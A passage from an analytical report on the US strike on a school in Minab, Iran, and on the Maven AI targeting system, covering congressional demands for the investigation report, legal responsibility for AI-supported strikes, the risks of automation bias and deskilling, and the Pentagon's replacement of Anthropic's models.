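Congress has pressed for the report without success. In June, senators added a clause to their draft defence bill that would block three-quarters of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). The block would last until he handed over unredacted investigations of civilian harm, including the one on Minab, according to AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In a letter of 13 July, 25 senators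 demanded the full investigation, an unclassified version, a plan to prevent a recurrence and a briefing, all within a week (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Pentagon told Reuters that the investigation was ongoing.

Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, followed with seven questions on 24 July. Several are about procedure: how analysts report concerns about a target, what happens to the target after that, and who must still sign off on the report. These are good questions because the Pentagon could answer them without revealing any intelligence about Iran. Pressure has also come from a Republican, Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees. He told AP that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

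The UN mission, which had opened its own investigation in March, found in September reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack", according to EconoTimes. But the mission cannot order the Pentagon to hand over its logs. Whether any commander is criminally responsible depends partly on what that person knew, and the evidence for that is in the unreleased report. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence already showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

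On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date by the 26th. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. By early December there was still no public sign of the report or of any disciplinary action. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

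### What has changed in Maven

The Pentagon has been quicker to change the software than to explain the strike. CENTCOM, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since February, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. CENTCOM has also added more open-source information about civilian activity and tightened its review of planned targets.

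If these functions had worked in February, they might well have caught the error, because the walls, the playground, the website and the 2019 note all contradicted the label. The changes also weaken the claim that AI had nothing to do with the strike. If Maven can now flag a building whose use has changed, somebody could have added that function before the war, but the people who set its requirements had apparently not made it a priority.

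Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. This restriction is sensible, because if software could change the official record by itself, one bad inference could mislabel a school as a barracks for every user. But it also means that a flag protects a building only while someone acts on it. Suppose Maven warns an analyst that a supposed depot is now a clinic, and the analyst removes it from that night's list. Unless the agency that owns the entry also corrects it, MIDB will still list the clinic as a depot, and a planner who uses another system or draws up a new list next year may nominate it again. The 2019 analyst also noticed that a building's use had changed, but the official entry stayed wrong for seven years.

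New warnings will also fail if commanders bypass them, as they reportedly did the old ones. The Pentagon could test the changes by running the current version of Maven on the target list for 28 February, using only the data available the day before. Investigators would learn whether it flags the school, how many other sites it flags, and how many of those warnings are correct. Staff could have checked 20 warnings in an afternoon, but with 600, commanders in a hurry would again be tempted to bypass them. The test might also reveal other civilian buildings that US forces have already bombed.

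The table below compares each of the four claimed gains with what happened in the Minab strike. Its entries on the targeting process rely mainly on accounts from anonymous officials.

| Claimed gain | What it contributed or made worse | What it failed to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Staff prepared the target list in minutes, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings to keep up the pace | Nobody used the time saved to check a fixed site again |
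| Coordination | The wrong label passed from the DIA to CENTCOM and into Maven's recommendations | The 2019 note never reached the people developing targets |
| Precision | The missiles apparently hit the building that planners had chosen, which made the wrong label deadlier | Accurate weapons did nothing to identify the building correctly |
| Records | Investigators could reportedly trace the analyst's note and the warnings | The records did not prevent the strike, and the public still cannot read the findings |

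## Who is legally responsible when an AI-supported strike is wrong

It seems that nobody who planned the Minab strike knew the building was a school. That may protect all of them from conviction for a war crime, but it does not make the strike lawful. A lawyer would ask five questions, each with its own test: whether the strike broke a rule, whether the state is responsible, whether anyone committed a crime, whether a superior is liable, and whether the victims can sue a company.

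### Why an honest mistake can be unlawful

If the staff bomb the workshop because they sincerely believe it assembles drones, and then find tractors, they may have breached the duty of distinction, because the building was not a military objective. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats this duty as objective, so a sincere but careless belief does not make the attack lawful. The United States is more lenient and accepts an attack if the commander believed, reasonably and in good faith, that the target was lawful.

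The duty to take precautions concerns what the staff did to check. A sincere belief does not satisfy it, because people can sincerely believe things they never checked. In the invented log, the staff had more than 15 hours and could have taken another photograph. Strictly speaking, their failure to check would have been a breach even if the building had been full of drones, though probably nobody would have investigated.

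Orenstein applies this reasoning to Minab. Because the building was fixed and US forces could observe it, he finds it hard to reconcile the use of such old data with a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. He counts the failure to verify as a violation separate from the attack on a civilian building. He adds that a military lawyer working from the same outdated classification would not have found the error.

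Software changes what is feasible. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that if a force has a system that improves its identification of targets, it must use it where feasible, but may not rely on it where its own analysts would do better. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), planners can also choose which datasets a targeting platform uses and have it flag old ones. The international lawyer Marta Bo, whose analysis it presents, considers a failure to set this up correctly a breach in itself. On that view, a force could commit the breach while configuring the platform, months before the strike.

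### What the state owes

The state's responsibility is usually the easiest to establish. Under the 2001 rules of the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, a state is responsible when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its obligations. Anything its armed forces do counts, even if they exceed their orders. West adds that a state that deploys an autonomous weapon accepts the risk that the weapon will behave unpredictably. That reasoning is even stronger for decision support, because a member of the armed forces approves the strike.

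A court could hold a state responsible even if no one person knew everything. If one office noted a building's new use and another put it on the target list, the state is answerable for both. In a criminal case, however, prosecutors must prove what a particular person knew.

A state that is legally responsible must stop the wrongful conduct, give appropriate guarantees that it will not happen again, and make full reparation. Human Rights Watch says reparation includes compensation and rehabilitation. Victims will struggle to enforce these duties. International courts can generally hear a case against a state only with that state's consent, and the right to bring the claim usually belongs to another state, not the victims' families.

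### What the accused had in mind

To convict, criminal courts need proof of a guilty state of mind. The definitions below follow Coco (2026), *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*. The examples apply them to an officer who approves a strike on the workshop because software labelled it "drone assembly".

| State of mind | Meaning | Example | Enough for a war crime? |
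|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanting a result, or knowing it will follow in the ordinary course of events | The officer wants to kill the bakers and uses the label as an excuse | Yes |
| Knowledge | Being aware that a fact is true or that a result will follow | The officer knows the label is false | Yes, together with intent |
| Recklessness | Seeing a substantial, unjustified risk and going ahead | The officer knows the model often mislabels repair shops and skips the check | Depends on the court and the crime |
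| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | The officer never asks how often the model is wrong | Generally not |

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires both intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise for a particular crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians. An officer who saw the risk and went ahead might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's case law but not under the Rome Statute.

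An officer who bombs a tractor repair shop because an AI system wrongly identified it as a drone factory has made what lawyers call a mistake of fact. The officer intended to bomb the building but believed it was a military target. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) suggests that liability may depend on whether the officer's reliance on the system was justified, given its known limitations. That test works for crimes that require only recklessness or negligence. If the crime requires knowledge, even a careless mistake can clear the officer, because the officer did not know the building was civilian.

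Training can weaken this defence. An officer who learned in a course that the current model mislabels one repair shop in five cannot easily deny knowing about the risk.

Lawyers disagree about how these standards apply to Minab. Orenstein thinks an error that came from an old database entry falls well short of intentionally attacking a civilian object, as long as nobody in the chain knew about the school. In the Asser Institute analysis, Bo agrees that failing to take precautions is not by itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She considers the failure at Minab so obvious that it would be hard to argue that the targeting staff had not at least consciously accepted the risk.

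Orenstein's conclusion fits the ICC's usual standard better, because showing that a risk was obvious does not prove that a particular person saw it. Bo's argument is stronger where recklessness is enough for liability. Both wrote in March, before CNN reported the bypassed warnings. If one of those warnings concerned the school itself, it could show that someone saw the risk.

Orenstein considers dereliction of duty, a US military offence, a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They would need to tie the failure to a specific person but would not have to prove any intention to hit a school. The offence covers only uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst who left the entry uncorrected could not face this charge.

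### One commander, three cases

The versions of the hypothetical strike below differ only in what commander D could see. In each, two bakers die and the building turns out to be a tractor repair shop.

| | D saw the warning | D should have seen it | D could not have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | D read that the label conflicted with an older entry, and approved the strike without a further check | The warning was in the file, but D did not open it | The software had merged the entries and discarded the old one, so the file showed no conflict |
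| Did the state fail to take precautions? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone else could feasibly have prevented or found the error |
| Did D commit a war crime? | Possibly, where recklessness is enough | Probably not | No |
| Did D commit a military offence? | Probably | Possibly | No |

Seeing the warning does not prove that D knew the building was civilian, since D may have thought the old entry worthless. A prosecutor would have to show that D recognised a substantial risk and had no good reason to take it. The fact that D had hours to get another photograph would be strong evidence against D. If drones had been leaving the building at that moment, D would have had a much better defence.

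In the invented log, D approved 45 targets in six minutes without opening this file, which matches the case in which D should have seen the warning. D could reply that the procedure left the review of individual files to the analyst and the lawyer. Whether that is a good defence depends on what D's orders required. If D avoided the file for fear of what it contained, a court might infer more than negligence.

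If D read everything and the screen showed no conflict, D is not to blame. The state may still be responsible, because whoever approved the merging rule could probably have kept old entries visible. If nobody could feasibly have found the error, the state took adequate precautions and would be responsible only under the objective reading of distinction, not the American one.

### Superiors and "digital subordinates"

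A commander who orders a strike is directly responsible for it. Command responsibility also makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes. According to Coco, the superior must have had effective control over the people who committed the crime, known or had reason to know of it, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be held responsible for a subordinate's crime if the commander "should have known" about it, a standard close to negligence. Orenstein describes a stricter test, conscious disregard of information that clearly indicated the crime, but the statute applies that test to civilian superiors. Even the lower standard rarely makes a commander liable for a mistaken strike, because a subordinate must first have committed a crime. If the analyst honestly mistook the workshop for a drone factory, there was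 probably no crime for the commander to prevent.

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders have to train their subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For an AI system, training would mean designing and testing it to comply with the law, and intervening would mean monitoring it and being able to stop it. Discipline would fall on the humans responsible. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, because they too influence which targets the system recommends.

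The main difficulty is that software cannot commit a crime. Coco, who regards AI as a tool, points out that command responsibility requires subordinates capable of criminal intent. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no intent, so they must still explain whose crime the commander failed to prevent. Their wider definition of a commander creates another difficulty because it includes developers, and a developer who trained a model two years before a strike cannot stop it or punish the officer who ordered it.

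Their other proposal is to treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator". Anyone who knowingly contributed to its use despite the risk of unlawful harm would be liable as an accessory, meaning someone who contributes to a crime without carrying it out. They base this on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader. Prosecutors charged him as a principal in an attack on the village of Bogoro, but in 2014 the ICC convicted him as an accessory for knowingly helping the group that carried it out.

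Katanga, however, helped people who meant to commit crimes. As Coco notes, the provision requires a group with a common purpose. Staff who mistake a repair shop for a drone workshop have no criminal purpose, so the developer is not assisting one. The provision fits a supplier who maintains a targeting system knowing that the client uses it to deliberately attack civilians, but Coco thinks existing law may already cover that supplier.

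Scharf and Bazzy prefer these adaptations to strict liability, which would allow convictions without proof of fault. They argue that fault is the traditional basis for punishing such serious crimes, and that strict liability would require a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute. Governments are reluctant to accept new limits, and reopening the Geneva Conventions could weaken them. These are good reasons to reject strict liability, but they don't show that judges can adopt the alternative without new law. Scharf and Bazzy would extend accessory liability to people who "should have known", although the ICC convicted Katanga on the basis of what he knew. They need that lower standard because punishing only knowing contributions would give developers a reason not to find out how their systems fail.

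Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, proposes that courts presume recklessness when a commander authorises high-risk decision support, unless the commander can show due diligence. This would make the prosecutor's case easier to prove, since the commander's side holds most of the evidence. But the Rome Statute forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused, so the ICC could not adopt the presumption without an amendment.

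### Suing the company

Victims have little chance of suing the US government for negligence, because the statute that permits such claims excludes the military's combatant activities in wartime. Contractors do not automatically share that protection. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, the American soldier Winston Hencely sued the contractor Fluor over skull and brain injuries he suffered while stopping an attacker in Afghanistan. The Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible because it had negligently supervised the attacker. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that federal law did not block Hencely's claims, according to Miller Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* (2026).

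Contractors can still use a defence from an older case, *Boyle*. It applies only where the government directed the contractor to do the very thing the claim is about, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp., et al* explains. If the Pentagon ordered a confidence threshold of 60, the supplier could probably use *Boyle* against a claim that 60 was too low. Its defence would be weaker if the Pentagon had asked for conflicting entries to stay visible and the supplier's engineers had hidden them.

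The bakers' families would still face a harder case than Hencely did. He was an American soldier injured by an enemy attacker, and his claim concerned conduct that broke military instructions. The families would be foreigners suing over a strike that US officers had ordered, and judges might decline to review a wartime choice of target. They would also have to prove that the company was careless and that this caused the deaths, even though an analyst, a lawyer and a commander had all approved the building as a target.

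According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*, the dissenting judges worried that such lawsuits could expose sensitive combat documents. This could give victims a reason to sue even if they expect to lose, because a court can order a company to produce records that the Pentagon refuses to publish. Congress could still change the law to protect contractors.

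In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court removed another way for foreign victims to sue technology suppliers. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of a persecuted religious group accused Cisco of developing surveillance technology that let the Chinese government identify and seize them. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that human rights lawyers had long used against companies. The court held that the statute does not allow lawsuits for aiding and abetting violations of international law, and that judges may not create new kinds of claim under it, as White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) reports. Foreign victims therefore cannot use the statute to sue a supplier of targeting software for aiding and abetting a war crime.

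### How wide the responsibility gap is

According to the responsibility-gap argument, the commander did not know that the label was wrong, the developer had no control over the strike, and everyone between them reasonably relied on someone else. West considers this worry overblown because commanders are allowed to use a system only if they are confident it will comply with the law, so a commander who chooses to use one accepts responsibility. West would ask whether the commander reasonably understood the system, authorised a lawful and intended use of it, and acted properly when something went wrong.

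These are good questions for a command inquiry, but West goes too far in suggesting that a commander who fails one of them is liable for any war crime that follows. A commander who negligently misunderstood the software has failed in a duty but may lack the state of mind a war crime requires. West accepts that nobody may be criminally liable when software fails in an unforeseeable way, and relies on state responsibility in those cases.

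Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer who defends autonomous weapons, argues that accountability gaps matter only if they are larger than those that already exist when human soldiers make mistakes. Bo (2025) responds in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, which covers decision support as well as autonomous weapon systems (AWS). Bo argues that nobody can make this comparison cleanly, because armed forces do not publish good figures on human error, and human and machine errors often cause one another. Bo also objects to treating the existing gap as inevitable.

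Bo examines what prosecutors must prove, starting with a criminal act. With an autonomous weapon, it may be unclear who launched the attack. Decision support mostly avoids this problem because a person orders the strike. For the defendant's state of mind, Bo expects the law to move from whether people intended the harm towards whether they knowingly took risks, and from what they did towards what they failed to supervise. Prosecutors must also show causation, which would depend on what the developer or user could have foreseen. If nobody can explain why the model labelled the target as it did, causation may be impossible to prove.

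Courts may also close the responsibility gap by unfairly blaming the operator. Bo cites research on aviation accidents, in which pilots continued to be blamed even as automated systems took over more of the flying. An analyst who clears 300 warnings in a shift could be blamed for a wrong strike in the same way.

Much of the difficulty in assigning responsibility predates AI. Criminal law already excused many honest mistakes, prosecutions for unlawful attacks were rare, and a targeting officer could blame the commander while the commander blamed the intelligence. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies such failures and builds them into institutions. At Minab, software may have "laundered" the old error, as Orenstein puts it, by giving an officer a better excuse to believe the information without making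 it more accurate.

Measured error rates raise a newer problem. Suppose a commander approves 45 targets and knows from tests that a tenth of the targets reaching that stage are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 45 are correct is:

0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent

The commander can be 99 per cent sure of attacking at least one wrong target without knowing which one. A prosecutor could argue that this amounts to knowing that a wrong attack will happen in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the crime concerns an attack on a particular building, and that the risk for each building was only one in ten. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving an AI targeting system, so no court had had to decide between these arguments. The defence has the better argument where the law requires knowledge, but a commander who made no attempt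 to find the four or five expected mistakes would be in a much weaker position where recklessness is enough.

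## Whether more useful systems make accountability harder

A commander who knows that a tenth of the targets on a list are wrong has good reason to want better software. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that advocates for ethical AI, objects that today's models are very inaccurate, and worries that militaries could use them to avoid accountability for mistakes. Better models would answer the complaint about accuracy. But a more troubling argument holds that better models could themselves make accountability harder. It has four premises:

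1. The more useful a system is, the more people rely on it.
2. As they rely on it more, the force strikes more targets and checks each one less independently.
3. Staff lose the skills, and the force loses the alternative methods, needed to challenge the system.
4. Stopping the system after an error becomes costly, so the force keeps using it.

If all four are true, each mistake becomes harder to catch and to answer for, even as the software improves.

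### How better software can cause more wrong strikes

A simple formula shows how this could happen:

wrong strikes = nominations × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

All the numbers below are invented.

| | Nominations | Error rate | Errors missed | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Better software, hurried review | 1,000 | 4% | 50% | 20 |
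| Better software, careful review | 1,000 | 4% | 20% | 8 |
| Better software, careful review, fewer nominations | 250 | 4% | 20% | 2 |

Suppose that with the old method, ten of 100 nominations are wrong and reviewers miss two of them. The better software is wrong less than half as often, with 40 errors in 1,000 nominations, but hurried reviewers miss 20 of them. In both cases, 2 per cent of nominations end in a wrong strike, so the force could truthfully say that its rate of wrong strikes per nomination had not risen. But it would have ten times as many wrong strikes to investigate. A team that needs four weeks for each investigation would take eight weeks to investigate two strikes and about a year and a half to investigate 20.

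Using new values divided by old ones, the number of wrong strikes falls only if:

change in nominations × change in error rate × change in share missed < 1

With hurried review, the force makes ten times as many wrong strikes, because it considers 10 times as many nominations, with 0.4 times the error rate, and reviewers miss 2.5 times the share of errors (10 × 0.4 × 2.5 = 10). If reviewers still missed half the errors, the error rate would have to fall below 0.4 per cent for 1,000 nominations to produce fewer than two wrong strikes. If the error rate stayed at 4 per cent, reviewers would have to catch more than 95 per cent of the errors. With careful review at that error rate, the force could consider up to 250 nominations, two and a half times as many as before, without making more wrong strikes.

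The formula does not account for how many people each wrong strike kills, or for the civilians who die in strikes on genuine targets. The comparison also assumes that the extra nominations are for targets the force would not otherwise have considered. If a force would consider the same 1,000 targets whatever tools it had, the old method would also lead to 20 wrong strikes, only more slowly. The argument therefore depends on whether speed leads to more strikes or only to the same strikes sooner.

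### Evidence on reliance, strikes and checking

People seem to rely more on systems that work. Analysts in Somalia disconnected early Maven when most of its detections were wrong. Harper reported that after the number of Maven users doubled in 2026, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that "once they see the power of it, they want to sign up". The Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

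Some of this growth comes from orders to use AI. One official told reporters about instructing staff not to bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official was discussing the Pentagon's general AI portal, not targeting, but a manager can impose the same rule on targeting staff.

Relying more on a better system is sensible as long as people use it for tasks it does well. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn that operators are likely to use loosely defined systems for tasks that developers have not tested. A model trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston, for example, may do badly in Germany or Russia. A system with an error rate of 4 per cent on one task may therefore have a much higher rate on another.

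It is harder to show that more useful systems lead to more strikes. The closest historical parallel is the Paveway, a precise bomb that Texas Instruments invented in the 1970s. *How Smart Bombs Enable Dumb Wars* (Bateman and Stern, 2026) argues that the Paveway made new kinds of "limited" American war possible in Libya, Iraq and Serbia, and persuaded leaders that precision could bring victory with little sacrifice. This argument is an interpretation of history, and those wars also had other causes.

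In Iran, the supply of munitions may have limited the number of strikes more than target processing did. Stanley said the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations around a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Pentagon is now extending Maven to supply chains and logistics, which could ease that limit. US forces kept bombing Iran in July, when Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. This suggests at least some strikes added to the total rather than just happening sooner.

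A more accurate system could weaken checking even if the volume of nominations stays the same and reviewers have as much time as before. If the error rate falls from one nomination in ten to one in 25, reviewers get used to longer runs of good files, which encourages automation bias.

Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* reports a similar concern from Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University London. She said that militaries promise human control over these systems, but that the systems exist to take humans "further out of the loop".

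Nobody has published the share of errors that US targeting staff miss, so the rise from 20 to 50 per cent in the example is plausible but unproven.

### Losing skills and alternatives

An analyst can challenge the label on the workshop only if they can work out what the building is from images and intercepted calls. No published test shows whether targeting staff are losing this skill, so the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

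Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants worked through 11 fraction problems, and about half of them could ask an AI assistant that already had the answers. All participants were then given three more problems to do without the assistant. Those who had previously had access to it solved 71 per cent of these, compared with 77 per cent for the rest.

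People who mainly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people without AI. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was removed. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants that hold back answers can prevent such losses, but have not yet made people perform better than those who never had AI.

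These were short sessions with ordinary people, whereas analysts have years of training. The fraction problems took about 15 minutes and carried no penalty for wrong answers. Still, a target nomination is more like an answer than a hint, and an analyst can get one with a few clicks.

The evidence on whether automation weakens professionals' skills is mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of experienced doctors who began using AI in colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4 per cent. But the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed, and other measures of detection did not clearly fall. The evidence is better in aviation, where automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to follow a situation,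 diagnose failures and decide what to do next. By contrast, classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Margondai and colleagues consider the question open for generative AI. Aviation seems the closest match to targeting, because an analyst, like a pilot, has to notice when something is wrong.

New analysts may never acquire the skill. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, published by the U.S. Army, describes instructors preparing a standardised eight-hour course because units are receiving the software so fast. Eight hours may be enough to learn to operate the software, but not to learn to recognise a drone workshop from above.

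The force is also giving up its older tools. Stanley told a cybersecurity summit in Washington that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, and that "the way we've always done it is the most risky course of action", Defense One reported. The old way had serious faults. Stanley told Congress that analysts used to spend 16-hour days watching drone video and switching between eight disconnected screens. But if the force retires those systems, nobody can run the workshop's file through one of them to see whether it gives a different answer. Auditors would also find it harder to test Stanley's claim that the old methods were riskier, because they could no longer compare those methods with Maven.

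Wood and Rebera propose that commanders decide each time whether to use an opaque system, so that its use never becomes routine and people keep exercising judgement. This could work for a weapon that a unit can leave in storage, but it would be much harder with a platform where a whole headquarters keeps its maps and target lists.

### Removing Claude from Maven

In 2026 a contract dispute showed how hard it is for the Pentagon to give up an AI model. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, wanted to bar the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered a six-month phase-out of its models.

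Maven contained workflows built with Anthropic's software. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said the leadership had a "whoa moment" when it realised how far it might depend on one supplier with no alternative, according to Fortune (2026). A Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026) described staff who delayed replacing the software and others who went back to searching data by hand in Excel. US forces were still using Claude in the war with Iran. The head of a security company estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. A Pentagon memo allowed exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to CBS News.

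The change took less time than that estimate. Vincent reported that Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Michael also said relying on one model had been a mistake. He was defending a decision that Anthropic was challenging in court, but Maven did keep running. The whole department stopped using Anthropic's products in early October, after missing an end-of-August target, according to Jeong (2026), who cited the BBC in the South Korean outlet iNews24.

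This is evidence against the claim that a force cannot give up AI it depends on, but the Pentagon replaced only one component and kept the platform running. Stopping Maven itself would mean losing the shared map and target lists, without many of the older systems it replaced to fall back on. After the Minab strike, CENTCOM altered Maven but kept using it. That may have been the right decision, since people had probably made the original error, but it doesn't show whether the Pentagon could have stopped using Maven mid-campaign.

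Replacing a model can also make checking harder for a time. Kahn, who studies automation bias, expressed concern to Scientific American that the risk of such bias would rise slightly during the change. People who had learned Claude's typical mistakes would keep looking for those while its replacement made different ones. They could therefore miss a larger share of errors even if the new model made fewer.

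### The cost of refusing a better system

Refusing useful software also harms people. In the example, if a force will consider 1,000 targets either way, the old method leads to 20 wrong strikes and better software with careful review leads to eight, so rejecting the software would cause 12 more. A slower force may also fail to stop a missile launcher before it kills someone.

Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023) argue in *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* that ignoring AI's capabilities could increase the risks to soldiers and civilians and would be "irresponsible and unethical". Military planners have more data than they can absorb and too little time, and both make them more prone to bias. Groups converge on one view, and people stay close to the first option they see. Helicopter crews choosing battle positions, for example, may anchor on the first list someone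 gives them. AI could process more of the evidence and automate the comparison of rival explanations, so that "tractor repair" stays on the screen as an alternative to "drone assembly".

They acknowledge that AI learns from past human decisions and can inherit human bias. Two of the four authors work at the Netherlands Defence Academy. Their paper is a short conceptual argument and does not compare the results of decisions made with and without AI. It gives good reasons to expect better decisions with AI but cannot show how many lives AI would save.

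Keith Dear, then at the technology company Fujitsu, went further on the panel that Computer Weekly reported, arguing that if a machine applies the legal tests for a target better than people do, it becomes unethical not to delegate the decision to it. His argument depends on a comparison between machines and people that nobody has published. Dear also said machines would make fewer "false negative" errors, which in targeting would usually mean missed targets. How often a machine approves wrong targets matters more for civilians.

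Defenders of AI can also point out that targeting without it was often unaccountable. When US forces in Afghanistan began using Palantir's data software in 2011, they discovered that they had raided one location at least 20 times, according to Lawfare. Until someone combined the records of those raids, nobody could ask why the forces kept going back. Software that records decisions can make such questions easier to ask, as long as investigators can read the records.

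Making fewer errors per strike is a moral gain because it lowers the risk to people near any particular strike, even if more strikes raise the total number of errors.

### Whether more AI could have prevented the Minab strike

Two weeks after the strike on the school, Ben Van Roo argued in *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran* that the strike showed the need for more AI. Van Roo co-founded Legion Intelligence, which sells AI to the US military, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He proposed that a language model compare each target's entry with recent satellite images, news reports and other public sources, and return the file to a person if the sources conflicted with the entry. For the school, he imagined the model finding playground equipment, an article about the school's opening and enrolment figures.

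Such a check could plausibly have caught the error, and the Pentagon has since added similar functions to Maven. But Van Roo wrote before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. A warning that listed a playground and a school website would have been harder to dismiss than a general note about old data, but someone would still have had to act on it.

Van Roo also estimated the benefit, assuming that 3 to 5 per cent of targeting decisions harm civilians and that language models would cut the number of such decisions by 5 to 8 per cent. The result is roughly two to four fewer incidents per 1,000 decisions, or 26 to 52 fewer across the 13,000 targets of Epic Fury. He admits that the result is rough, and both inputs are rough guesses too. Even if they are right, the gain would be cancelled if strikes increased by only 5 to 9 per cent.

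Van Roo accepts that leaders may order more strikes if each one harms fewer civilians, but argues that refusing to improve precision for that reason means "keeping the tools blunt so the political cost stays high" while other people die as a result. This is a strong argument against rejecting the software, but it doesn't rule out limiting the number of targets, which would preserve the gain in precision.

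### A problem of technology or of institutions

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that successful commercial AI benefits from favourable institutional conditions that may be missing in war. In targeting, the software and its data largely determine the error rate, while commanders decide how many target nominations to consider and how many people check them. If the institution is at fault, a better model may only help it make mistakes faster. The following observations would help to show whether the fault lies with the software or the institution.

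| What to examine | Suggests a problem of technology | Suggests a problem of institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Two commands with the same software but different workloads | Both miss a similar share of errors | The busier command misses more |
| The same reviewers, with the same time per file, before and after a more accurate version | They miss a larger share of errors afterwards | They miss the same share |
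| Where a wrong target came from | An output that competent staff had no means of checking | A record that someone had questioned, or a warning that someone bypassed |
| Why nobody can explain a strike | Nobody can reconstruct the output, even with full records | The force kept no records or will not release them |

The public evidence on Minab points mainly to institutional failures. An analyst had noticed that the site's use had changed, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings, and the Pentagon has withheld the findings. Hegseth had also halved the staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office and closed its civilian-protection centre, according to a Brennan Center report relayed by 3DTested. In Somalia, the number of strikes rose and fell with changes of president even as Maven spread.

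The most important evidence on whether more useful systems make accountability harder would be a comparison of the same reviewers before and after the software improves, but nobody has published one for targeting staff. If reviewers miss more errors because the software has become more accurate, even a careful force with plenty of reviewers has a problem. But if they miss more only when rushed, a commander can prevent it by adding reviewers or considering fewer targets.

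A force that wanted ten times as many targets used to need many more analysts, some of whom might have noticed mistakes. Software can now produce those targets without the extra analysts, so a commander has to decide separately to pay for people to check the targets.

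## Which safeguards preserve accountability, and what each costs

US rules set no minimum for that checking. The law of war requires feasible precautions but leaves commanders to judge what is feasible. Legislators, campaigners and some retired officers want more specific safeguards, ranging from a limit on the age of target data to a ban on basing any targeting decision on AI. Each would mean some loss of speed, secrecy or staff time, and a force could formally comply with any of them without making anyone more answerable for a strike.

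### The rules now in force

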